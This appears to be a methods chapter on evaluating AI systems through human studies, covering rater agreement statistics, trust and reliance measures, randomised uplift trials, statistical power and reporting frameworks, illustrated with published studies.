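Independent evaluators such as METR do not sell the models they test. METR did not need any AI developer's permission to study programmers using tools already on sale. But the developer of an unreleased model controls access to it and can set conditions on what an evaluator publishes. An evaluator that wants access again may hesitate to criticise the model harshly. Evaluation can also be a business. Several people at Arena, a company that compares AI models, co-wrote the study by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues.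 They could analyse 442,516 real sessions, far more than most universities could collect, but the company may benefit if others adopt its methods.

Governments have some access to AI models that universities lack. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced similar arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Publicly funded institutes don't need to sell a product, but they still depend on companies' cooperation, and officials may withhold findings for security or political reasons.

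ARIA is a more open government programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out the three levels of testing, and NIST gave separate roles to the testers and to the assessors who judged the output. NIST calls the organisations that submitted applications "participants", which can confuse readers used to the ordinary meaning. These organisations gave NIST access through a programming interface. Field testers first chatted about any topic they liked, then did the set tasks. The TV task stood in for tests involving more serious secrets, because an application that reveals a plot twist when told not to might also reveal private information.

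Field testing takes longer to organise than a benchmark, partly because it requires human-subjects research protocols, as *Reality Check* (2025) points out. In NIST's ARIA pilot, seven annotators labelled 508 conversations. NIST published its instructions, questionnaires and example scores, but identified the applications in those examples only by letter, so a shopper could not use the report to choose a meal planner. ARIA is not meant to certify products, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

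*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the public red-teaming exercise, in which 457 people enrolled. About 40 researchers took part in a second exercise at a conference in Virginia in October 2024. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways to get around AI systems' safeguards, but the government never released the results, reportedly for political reasons. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the participants' report never appeared and hints at the change of US administration in January 2025, but doesn't establish the reason. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* later discussed the exercise without naming the government partner.

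## Whether the measurements are consistent and measure what they claim

Before relying on the annotators' risk scores in NIST's ARIA pilot, a reader would want to know whether other annotators would have given similar scores, and whether the scores reflect risk rather than, say, how polite an application's responses were. These are questions of reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement, and construct validity, which is whether it captures the quality that researchers say it captures.

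### Kinds of consistency

Ma and colleagues describe several ways to check consistency, and a study of an AI tutor could use all of them:

- Across raters: two teachers who mark the same conversation should give similar marks.
- Across questions: if three survey questions all ask how useful the tutor is, a student who agrees with one should tend to agree with the others.
- Across occasions: a student who rates the same conversation again a week later should give about the same rating.
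- Across versions: if students take one exam before using the tutor and a different one afterwards, the exams should be equally hard. Otherwise an easier second exam will look like learning.

Repeating a measurement tests its consistency only if what is being measured has stayed the same. A student's trust in the tutor may fall after a bad week, so a lower score the second time is not necessarily an error. Consistency is simpler to check for a model judge, because a researcher can submit the same conversation twice and see whether the score changes.

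### Agreement between raters

Suppose two raters each label 100 letters good or bad, and they agree on 80. That sounds high, but two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If pₒ is 0.80 and pₑ is 0.50, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the raters achieved 60% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

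Another pair of raters agree on 90 letters, but each of them calls 90% of the letters good (all these numbers are invented).

| | Second rater: good | Second rater: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: good | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First rater: bad | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

By chance, both would say "good" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "bad" 1% of the time, so pₑ is 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Although this pair agree more often than the first pair, they are worse at agreeing on which letters are bad. At least one of them called 15 letters bad, and they agreed on just 5 of those. Someone who labelled every letter good without reading it would also agree with the first rater 90% of the time, but with a kappa of zero. A high percentage of agreement can therefore mislead in safety testing, where most replies are harmless and the few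 bad ones matter most. Because kappa depends on how common each label is, researchers should publish the counts as well.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected if their ratings were shuffled at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It works with any number of raters, even if some skipped some items, and it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. Ma and colleagues used it in their own review of 39 papers. They independently classified two papers, got an alpha of 0.69, discussed their disagreements and divided up the other 37. Because the 0.69 comes from only two papers, it is weak evidence of how consistently they classified the rest.

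### Agreement between questions

Questionnaires usually contain several questions about the same thing, because one badly understood question then does less damage. Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's, measures how well the answers hang together:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

k is the number of questions, and variance measures how widely people's scores spread. Take three questions with a variance of 1 each and a total score with a variance of 6. Alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75.

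The formula works because the total varies more when the answers are related. If answers to the three questions were uncorrelated, their variances would add up to 3 and alpha would be 0. If each person gave the same answer to all three, the total would have a variance of 9 and alpha would be 1. A variance of 6 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.5 between the questions.

By convention, an alpha of 0.7 is acceptable and 0.9 is excellent, but alpha also rises with the number of questions. Six questions with the same average correlation of 0.5 would have an alpha of 0.86. Asking one question in six slightly different ways would raise it further while adding almost no information. Alpha assumes that the questions measure a single quality, so a high value cannot prove that they do.

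### How a consistent measure can be wrong

Raters can agree because they make the same mistake. For example, two people without medical training might rate chatbot advice for accuracy and agree closely, with a kappa of 0.9. If both reward fluent, confident writing, both will give high marks to a fluent error. Adding ten more raters with the same habit would make the average steadier but no more accurate. Researchers could detect this by rewriting some of the advice in clumsy prose, without changing its content, and checking whether the marks fall.

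Low reliability also limits validity. If a questionnaire's reliability is 0.75, its scores can be expected to correlate at most about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75) with any other measure, even a perfectly reliable one. A weak correlation between two measures may therefore be due only to noise in one of them.

Measures of creativity, trust and teamwork need much more justification than measures of outcomes such as the time a task takes. Researchers test their construct validity, meaning whether they measure what they claim to, in several ways. They use factor analysis to find groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, which shows whether a questionnaire measures one thing or several. They also compare the scores with other measures, expecting strong correlations with related qualities and weak ones with unrelated qualities. They can check whether the scores differ between cases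 that ought to differ. The most demanding test is whether the scores predict what people do.

### A teamwork questionnaire from start to finish

Researchers at Honda and the University of Lübeck took most of these steps with two new questionnaires, presented in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026). Respondents use the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to rate how cooperative a partner was, and the Teaming Perception Scale to report whether working together felt like being a team.

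The researchers started from earlier theoretical work on joint activity, which listed eight traits of a good partner, such as making its intentions visible and knowing its own limits. They turned these traits into 15 statements, such as that the agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve". The teaming scale has nine statements: three about the team, three about the respondent's own contribution ("Self") and three about the partner's contribution. People rate each statement from 1 to 6.

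A total of 409 people took part in three studies:

- 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints. Each student played two games with another person, two with a program that followed rules drawn from human play, and two with a program that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.
- 182 online participants checked facts in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot, which differed in how well they served the user's goal.
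- 133 drivers of electric cars rated Tesla's trip planner on the cooperativity scale only, because the planner has too little agency to seem like a teammate.

In the card game data, factor analysis suggested that the cooperativity scale measured a single quality. The researchers dropped one statement, about whether the partner realised that the two players had different approaches, because it fitted poorly and left people unsure how to answer. The remaining 14 statements had an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. A single-factor model fitted acceptably in most of the eight sets of ratings, but poorly in the ratings of a chatbot that added sources without being asked.

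The results for the teaming scale were less clear. Different methods of factor analysis suggested one, two or three factors, and the three-factor version grouped the statements differently from the theory. Attig and colleagues kept the theoretical grouping, partly because it fitted the chatbot data as well or better. Average alphas were 0.91 for statements about the team, 0.77 for those about the partner and only 0.55 for those about oneself.

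The ratings from the card game help to explain the low figure.

| Average rating, 1 to 6 | Human partner | Rule-based program | Learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Teaming: partner | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Teaming: self | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Teaming: all nine statements | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Attig and colleagues had predicted that people would rate the human highest and the learning program lowest, and the cooperativity scores followed that order. Just before filling in the questionnaires, the students learned whether their partner had been human. This might explain the human's small lead over the rule-based program, but it cannot explain the much larger difference between the two programs.

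People rated their own contribution about equally highly whoever they played with. They may have overrated themselves, or they may really have contributed equally with every partner, since Hanabi forces players to cooperate. Either way, the Self statements are of little use for judging the partner. Including them in the overall score shrinks the gap between the human and the learning program from about 2 points to 1.2. The researchers recommend reporting the three parts separately.

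Comparisons with other questionnaires gave weaker support. Cooperativity had an average correlation of 0.74 with how competent the partner seemed, 0.57 with how warm it seemed and 0.53 with how useful it was. The order was roughly as predicted, but the researchers had expected the lower correlations to be weaker. People answered all the questionnaires in one sitting, so someone in a good mood might have rated everything highly. Including a measure that should be unrelated to cooperativity would have been a better test for this, but there wasn't one. The cooperativity scale also correlated at 0.76 to 0.83 with the team statements in the card game, so the two scales may overlap more than their theories suggest.

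Attig and colleagues have not yet shown that scores on the cooperativity scale predict behaviour. They propose comparing the scores with error rates, how often people override the AI, and whether people say "we" when describing the work. For now, the scale is a reasonable way to compare how cooperative different partners seem, but a high score is not evidence that the work went well.

### What studies of trust measure

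Research on trust often doesn't define the term, whereas research on cooperativity started from an agreed list of traits. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviewed 83 papers and found that only 22 defined trust, in 11 different ways. The most common definition describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed.

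On this view, people can trust something only if they have something to lose. In 12 of the studies, participants had nothing at stake, not even game points. Vereschak and colleagues argue that such studies measure confidence rather than trust. They also found 21 different questionnaires in 32 papers. Nineteen of those papers had changed an existing questionnaire, for example by dropping questions, and none had validated the changes. An altered questionnaire may still work, but evidence for the original is not enough to show that it does.

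Later validation studies of trust questionnaires have divided trust in different ways. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested a 12-question scale on people who had watched videos of a chatbot or a self-driving car. Factor analysis split the scale into seven questions about trust and five about distrust. The two groups also related differently to other measures, which suggests that distrust is more than low trust, and that the split is not just an effect of negative wording, which can make questions cluster together. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) instead found separate factors for cognitive trust, a judgement of the AI's ability, and affective trust, which is emotional. Both results can be right, because factor analysis can sort only the questions that researchers chose to ask.

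### Saying and doing

Even a good measure of trust might not show whether people follow an AI's advice. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said AI made things up and was bad at maths, but they used it anyway. One said it was the only help available at 2 AM. Someone can also trust an AI but ignore its advice, perhaps because an employer's rules require a second opinion.

A study of pilots compared reported trust with behavior more directly, though it used ordinary automation and not an AI model. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators manage four simulated tasks at once, which they could hand to automation. Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how they used the automation. They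 were more likely to accept its prompts when their workload was high. With only 17 people, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the wider literature on automation in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation between the two across people was also quite low.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) seems to contradict this, reporting correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between people's latest trust rating and how often they switched to the AI's answer. However, the researchers grouped the interactions by trust rating and correlated the group averages. As with SimulatorArena's model judge, such correlations can be very high even if trust ratings are poor predictors of what one person will do next. The findings may also be compatible, because people might follow advice more often at moments when they trust it more, even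 if trusting people do not follow it more than others overall.

People's intentions are easier to predict than their actions. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question trust scale that predicted whether people intended to rely on an AI, but those intentions were self-reported. The review recommends keeping trust, reliance and dependency separate. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) is careful about this distinction. It asked users of a literature-review tool how far they trusted its summaries "without additional human checking", but did not take high ratings as proof that people would skip checks, partly because users might have thought the question meant checks beyond those the tool already required.

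### Disagreement about reliance

Recording behaviour avoids some of these problems, but researchers still have to decide how to label it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and identified three labelling systems, which can each give the same behaviour a different label.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
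|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

The traditional system leaves out the person's first answer. The appropriateness system counts only cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. The dominance system is based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Ten studies used the first system, ten the second and two the third. The radiologist's overreliance was 70% by one calculation and 50% by another because of the top row of the table. A reader who compares "overreliance" across papers without checking how each defines it could mistake a difference in definition for a difference in behaviour.

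Even the meaning of "reliance" varies. Ranes and colleagues used it to mean the share of time that the automation was on. Vereschak and colleagues define it in one place as following a recommendation and in another as asking for one.

Raees and Papangelis also question how far these behavioural measures apply outside the laboratory. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. The measures are mostly designed for advice that is either right or wrong and that people either accept or reject. None of the measures in the table covers someone who asks a chatbot for a draft letter and keeps two of its five paragraphs.

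### Combining methods, and what to do when they disagree

Since every method has faults, Ma and colleagues recommend triangulation, which means studying a question with several methods that have different weaknesses. Two questionnaires completed in the same sitting are a poor combination, because the same mood or wish to please can distort both. A questionnaire paired with a record of behaviour is better. Physical measurements can be hard to interpret. Researchers have used heart rate and sweating as signs of low trust, on the theory that distrust causes stress, but stress has many other causes, and the studies that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed found no relationship between these measurements and trust.

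Methods sometimes give different results because they measure different things. When the aviators used automation for 10% more of the time, their task scores rose by about one point, but they did not report a lower workload. These results are compatible because automation can improve performance without making the work feel easier.

Conflicting results are harder to interpret when two methods seem to measure the same thing. Suppose doctors rate their trust in an AI at 2 out of 7 but end up with its answer in 90% of cases (again, invented numbers). They may have misunderstood the questionnaire, agreed with the AI independently, or been too busy to check its answers. To test the first explanation, researchers could ask some of the doctors what they thought the question meant. For the second, they could have doctors record an answer before seeing the AI's, which would show how often the two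 agreed anyway. For the third, they could give a random half of the doctors more time and see whether they overruled the AI more often.

If the disagreement remains, the researchers should report both results and base each conclusion on the measure that most directly tests it. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors feel comfortable with the AI can use the ratings. To find out whether the doctors catch the AI's mistakes, the hospital has to give them cases in which the AI is wrong and count how many they correct.

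## Whether the AI caused the difference, and where the result holds

If a hospital's doctors make fewer mistakes after getting an AI model, the AI may not be the reason. They may have had easier cases, or the doctors who chose to use it may already have been the most careful. A study has internal validity if it rules out explanations like these, and external validity if its result also holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. It also needs statistical validity, which means enough data to support its conclusion.

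### What random assignment secures

Each doctor has two possible scores, Y(1) with the AI and Y(0) without it. The AI's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both scores for the same cases at the same time. Randomly assigning doctors to work with or without the AI lets researchers estimate the average effect, because it tends to make the two groups alike, even in ways nobody measured.

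This reasoning assumes that everyone in the AI group gets the same AI, and that nobody's score depends on which group someone else is in. Random assignment also makes the groups alike only at the start, and they can become different if people drop out. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), adults in Argentina solved a written business problem with or without an AI assistant. Of the 1,795 people assigned to a group, 1,174 finished. Similar proportions finished in both groups (64% with AI and 66% without), and the finishers' backgrounds were similar across the groups, so drop-out probably does not explain the results.

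### What people who run these trials report

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked researchers what goes wrong in uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes what people can do. They approached 53 experts and, in July and August 2025, interviewed the 16 who agreed. An earlier version of the paper appeared as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*.

The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. Seven studies were about whether AI could help someone cause serious harm. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16, for commercial or security reasons, so interviews are one of the few ways to learn from them.

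Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges and nine solutions. The table pairs each challenge with solutions that they link to it.

| Challenge | Validity at risk | Do the usual remedies work? | Proposed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only part of the real activity | Construct | Largely | Shared libraries of standard tasks |
| Deciding what the control group may use | Construct | Not well enough | Agreed conventions for control groups |
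| Recruiting the right people | External | Largely | Studying phased product rollouts |
| Differing and changing skill with AI | Internal, external | Not well enough | Training people or measuring their skill |
| Keeping the AI the same | Construct, internal | Little precedent | Fixed model versions |
| Sharing between groups and secret AI use | Internal | Not well enough | Monitoring, blocking and separating groups |
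| Effects of expectations | Internal, external | Not well enough | Further analysis afterwards |
| Secrecy about methods | External | Largely | Advisory boards and restricted access to details |
| Applying results to other models and times | External | Largely | All of the above |

The ninth solution is to use AI to speed up the research, for example by having AI agents try out a study before anyone recruits participants.

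The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and the interviews show which problems practitioners worry about but don't measure how often each one distorts a result. Fourteen of the 16 practitioners worked at US institutions, and only one worked at an AI company. Shen Zhou Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners.

### When the AI changes during the study

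Keeping the AI the same throughout a trial is the only challenge that Paskov and colleagues call native to language models, meaning that it arises from properties of these systems and that earlier trials offer little guidance. A tablet's ingredients stay the same throughout a drug trial, but a developer can change a chatbot's model, safety filters or hidden instructions at any time, without telling the researchers, and for some users before others. One interviewee noticed that nominally the same model had started refusing more requests. Other online software can also change during a trial, so "native" may be too strong, but a small update to a language model can affect its answers to almost anything.

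When an AI system is updated during a study, the harm to the results depends on who gets the new version. If everyone in the AI group gets it on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a changing product rather than one model. If only some people in the group have it, the group no longer receives a single treatment, and the researchers may not know who used which version.

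Some researchers accept changes to the AI models during a study because they want it to resemble real life. Hong and colleagues gave their AI group two new models as they came out, on days 28 and 35. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 halfway through collecting data. Only 11% of participants used it, and it had no significant effect on the results.

### Control participants who use AI

Keeping a new drug away from a control group is fairly easy, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Suppose people score 50 points without AI and 70 with it, and 30% of the control group secretly use it. The control group's average rises by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, to 56, and the measured difference falls from 20 points to 14. If AI helps everyone equally:

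measured difference = effect of using AI × (share using it in the AI group − share using it in the control group)

The difference also shrinks when people in the AI group ignore the AI. In the Argentine experiment, 84% of the AI group used the assistant, and an estimated 13% of the control group used some AI despite instructions not to. The gap in use was therefore about 70 percentage points, as in the example.

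To estimate AI use in the control group, Cruces and colleagues recorded who left the experiment's web page and saved a copy of each answer every minute. They then checked the answers of control participants who had left the page. They found direct signs of AI, such as emojis or pieces of a chatbot conversation, for 6% of the control group, and sudden jumps in word count for another 7%. These checks could miss someone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and retyped it slowly, and might wrongly flag someone who pasted in their own notes.

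Removing participants who broke the rules, as some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested, can bias the result. If the weakest participants are the most likely to cheat, removing them leaves an unusually strong control group and makes the AI look less helpful than it is. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this bias by comparing everyone according to their assigned group, whether or not they followed the rules. It measures the effect of offering people AI, which is what an employer deciding whether to buy it needs to know.

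Researchers can estimate the effect of using AI by dividing the effect of being offered it by the difference in the share of people who used it between those offered it and those not, as in 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20. In the Argentine data, being offered AI raised less-educated participants' scores by 1.24 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), which implies about 1.8 for those who used it because they were offered it. This calculation assumes that the offer affected scores only through AI use.

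Prevention is better than correction, though no method is complete:

- Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in that group admitted occasional use. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.
- *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an online writing experiment that asked people to work in full-screen mode and stopped the control group from pasting text. The researchers also checked whether people paused and backtracked as writers normally do. They excluded one person who barely did, although that person might just have been a confident writer.
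- In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), supervisors watched students in a computer room, and an exit survey asked which AI tools they had used.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested an amnesty at the end of the study, when participants could admit to using AI without losing their pay. Large rewards for good results make participants try harder but also give the control group more reason to cheat.

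### Shared answers

A worker with AI may pass a useful template to a colleague in the control group, who then benefits without using the AI, so the measured effect shrinks. Researchers can prevent some of this by keeping the groups apart, as Hong and colleagues did with separate laboratory spaces. They can also assign whole teams or classes to one condition, as in the Turkish maths experiment. That method needs more participants, because 30 pupils with the same teacher provide less information than 30 unconnected pupils.

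An AI's effect on one case can also carry over to other cases decided by the same person. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) considers trials that randomly select the court cases in which a judge sees an AI's prediction. If a few poor predictions lead the judge to stop trusting the AI, those predictions also affect later defendants. The cases are then not independent, even though each was assigned separately. Randomly assigning judges instead of cases would avoid this problem, but a court may not have enough judges.

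### Expectations and effort

Drug trials use placebos so that patients don't know which group they are in. Zhang and colleagues point out that no placebo exists for access to a language model. People know whether they have access, and this may change how hard they work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some people in the control group may give up because they feel disadvantaged, which exaggerates the AI's benefit, while others may work harder to prove that they can do without it, which hides some of the benefit.

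Researchers can test the effect of expectations separately by giving people a fake AI. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), von Felten, Müller and Schöning told 28 students that AI was improving their computer mouse in two of three rounds of a clicking task, although the mouse was the same throughout. The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but they were no faster or more accurate and did not find the task easier. Earlier experiments had mixed results, and some found faster reactions. Clicking on targets also leaves less room for extra effort than writing a report does, so the study is only weak evidence that expectations don't matter in trials of chatbots.

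Researchers can at least hide from assessors which group produced each result. In the laboratory trial, two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before assessment, and the assessors did not know whose work they were judging. This prevents biased marking but does not control for differences in participants' effort. Paskov and colleagues add that enthusiasm for AI is part of how people use it in ordinary life, so whether to remove the effect of enthusiasm depends on whether the study is about the model or how people use it.

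### Skill with AI

Random assignment should spread skilled AI users evenly between groups, but a small trial may by chance put most of them in one group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to balance the three groups in a misuse study by participants' previous experience with language models. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to groups.

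The harder problem is that users' skill keeps changing. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that a complete novice might gain little from AI today but succeed at the same task after six months of practice. A trial with novices is therefore weak evidence about experienced users, even if the model stays the same. People can also misjudge when to use AI. According to experts interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, participants often use AI less than researchers expect, but some rely on it so much that they forget they can search the internet.

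### What a result shows once the model is replaced

Suppose a chatbot raises scores by 20 points in a trial, and the developer replaces it a month later. The result still holds for the old chatbot and the people who used it. The new one might help more because its answers are better, or less because people stop checking them. METR's finding that AI slowed experienced programmers, for example, was out of date within about a year.

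Findings about why an effect occurred may hold for longer than estimates of its size. For example, participants in the Oxford trial often left out important symptoms, so researchers testing a newer chatbot know to check whether it asks about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned.

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that people often confuse how well users do with an AI now and how well they would do a few years after its release, when they have had more practice. A trial measures the first, but safety decisions often depend on the second. Another interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem when the standard of comparison keeps moving. If each year's model adds 4 points over the previous year's, no single trial looks alarming, but the total after five years is 20 points. Comparing every model with the same starting point would show the full increase.

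Researchers have proposed several ways of keeping up:

**Frozen versions.** A developer keeps an exact copy of a model available until the study ends. This protects internal validity, but the results may apply to a model that few people still use. This approach also depends on the developer's cooperation.

**Repeated trials.** A new trial for each model gives the most direct answer, but Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, say that a trial can take months and is not practical for every release. If results improve between two trials, the newer model may be better, or people may have become better at using AI. Including the old model, unchanged, in the new trial would help to separate these causes. If the two trials have similar participants, a change in the old model's results would reflect changes in how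 well people use AI, and the difference between the models in the new trial would reflect the technology.

**Phased rollouts.** Companies often give a new tool to some workers before others, which can provide a comparison at little extra cost. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that Alibaba randomly gave some of 647 customer service workers an AI system in August 2024. The experiment covered 680,676 chats with real customers, but everyone got the system after about two weeks, so it could not measure long-term effects. When access is not random, researchers can compare changes over time between people with and without the tool, as *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) does for a tool that writes cover letters. This works only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

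If different teams use a standard library of tasks, their results are easier to compare, and they can share the work of designing good tasks. But participants can look up published tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, some participants found test questions in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one benchmark early.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest running a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then turning those points into automatic tests for later models. This would be much cheaper than repeating the trials, but researchers would still have to check occasionally that the automatic scores predict what people can do.

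### How many people a trial needs

A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if a real effect of a given size exists. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2(a + b)² / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, a is 1.96 for a p-value threshold of 0.05 or 2.81 for 0.005, and b is 0.84 for 80% power. For an effect of half a standard deviation, this gives 63 people per group at the 0.05 threshold and 107 at 0.005. Lakens (2014) gives 64 for the first case, using a slightly more exact method. If letters of complaint vary with a standard deviation of 14 points, half a standard deviation is 7 points.

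Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people needed. With 15 people per group, a trial has 80% power only for an effect of about one standard deviation or more, which is 14 points on the letters. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 110 participants. With 55 in each of two groups, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 0.53 standard deviations at the 0.05 significance threshold and 0.70 at 0.005.

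If people in the control group secretly use AI, a trial needs more participants to detect the same effect. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* explains that the required sample grows with 1/p², where p is the difference between the groups in the share of people who use AI. If everyone in the AI group and 30% of the control group use AI, p is 0.7 and the trial needs about twice as many people as it would if no one in the control group used AI.

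| True effect of using AI, in standard deviations | Per group, threshold 0.05 | Per group, threshold 0.005 | Threshold 0.005, 30% of controls using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 107 | 220 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 170 | 340 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 300 | 600 |

Small trials can exaggerate effects as well as miss them. With 15 people per group, a difference has to be at least about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, any significant result in the right direction will be at least 2.5 times the true effect.

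Even a carefully planned trial can have too little statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the main tasks. Only about 6% of all participants finished them. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

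### A strict threshold or a rich description

The 2026 trial guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about what AI causes. Their reasons are that early studies set precedents in a young field and that researchers have many ways to analyse their data. They allow a looser threshold for direct repeats of earlier studies and for very large trials registered in advance.

Suppose researchers test 100 AI tools, of which 10 really help, and each trial has 80% power. They will detect about 8 of the useful tools. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 4.5 of the 90 useless tools will seem to have an effect, so more than a third of the significant results will be false. At 0.005, only about 0.45 useless tools will pass, and about 5% of the significant results will be false. Keeping the same power requires samples about 70% larger, according to the Center for Open Science's *We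 should redefine statistical significance*.

Romero-Severson and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They gave ten laboratory employees without relevant experience a three-day task. Five had an AI model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it completed the task. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about half the time. Even if all five people with AI had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the p-value would have been about 0.008, so the study could not have met the guidelines' threshold.

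Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis tests do not make sense for uplift studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record the mistakes people make at each stage and give observations of how people use the AI as much weight as the numbers. While preparing the study, they noticed that an AI with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. A developer can act on that finding, which a success rate alone would not have revealed.

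Differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them and to assign them to groups at random. A detailed description of five people can show how AI helped or confused them, but not whether people generally succeed more often with it. Romero-Severson and colleagues do want larger studies. For a determined person with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group to detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. A group of 100 would still have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success.

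The strict threshold also makes real effects easier to miss. With 64 people per group and a true effect of half a standard deviation, moving from 0.05 to 0.005 cuts the power from 80% to about 50%. In a test of whether a model is dangerous, missing a real effect may be worse than a false alarm. Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, argue that researchers should choose a threshold for each study and explain why. That seems better suited to this field, where one trial may help a company choose a writing assistant and another may help decide whether to release a model.

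The two approaches can be used together. The guidelines also recommend using interviews, screen recordings and chat logs, and describing evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" rather than dividing results into significant and non-significant. Hong and colleagues combined a large randomised trial with a detailed record of the work. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and in the chat logs, people got useful step-by-step instructions for some tasks and wrong answers for others.

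## What reporting frameworks ask researchers to disclose

Readers can judge a trial only if the researchers tell them which version of the model people used, what the control group had and how many people dropped out. A reporting framework is a checklist or card that lists what to disclose. A completed checklist shows only that the researchers reported the information. The framework doesn't explain how to run a study, rate how well researchers ran it or certify that a product or study meets some standard.

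A fully reported study can therefore still be poor. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It states that a developer's report can comply even if its tests are "highly flawed", as long as readers have enough information to notice the flaws.

The same is true of the card that Ma and colleagues filled in for LearnLM-Tutor, a Google chatbot for students. About 60 teaching experts judged the chatbot's replies, with at least three rating each one. Their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.3). Reporting that figure lets readers discount the ratings but does not make them more reliable.

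### The SPHERE card

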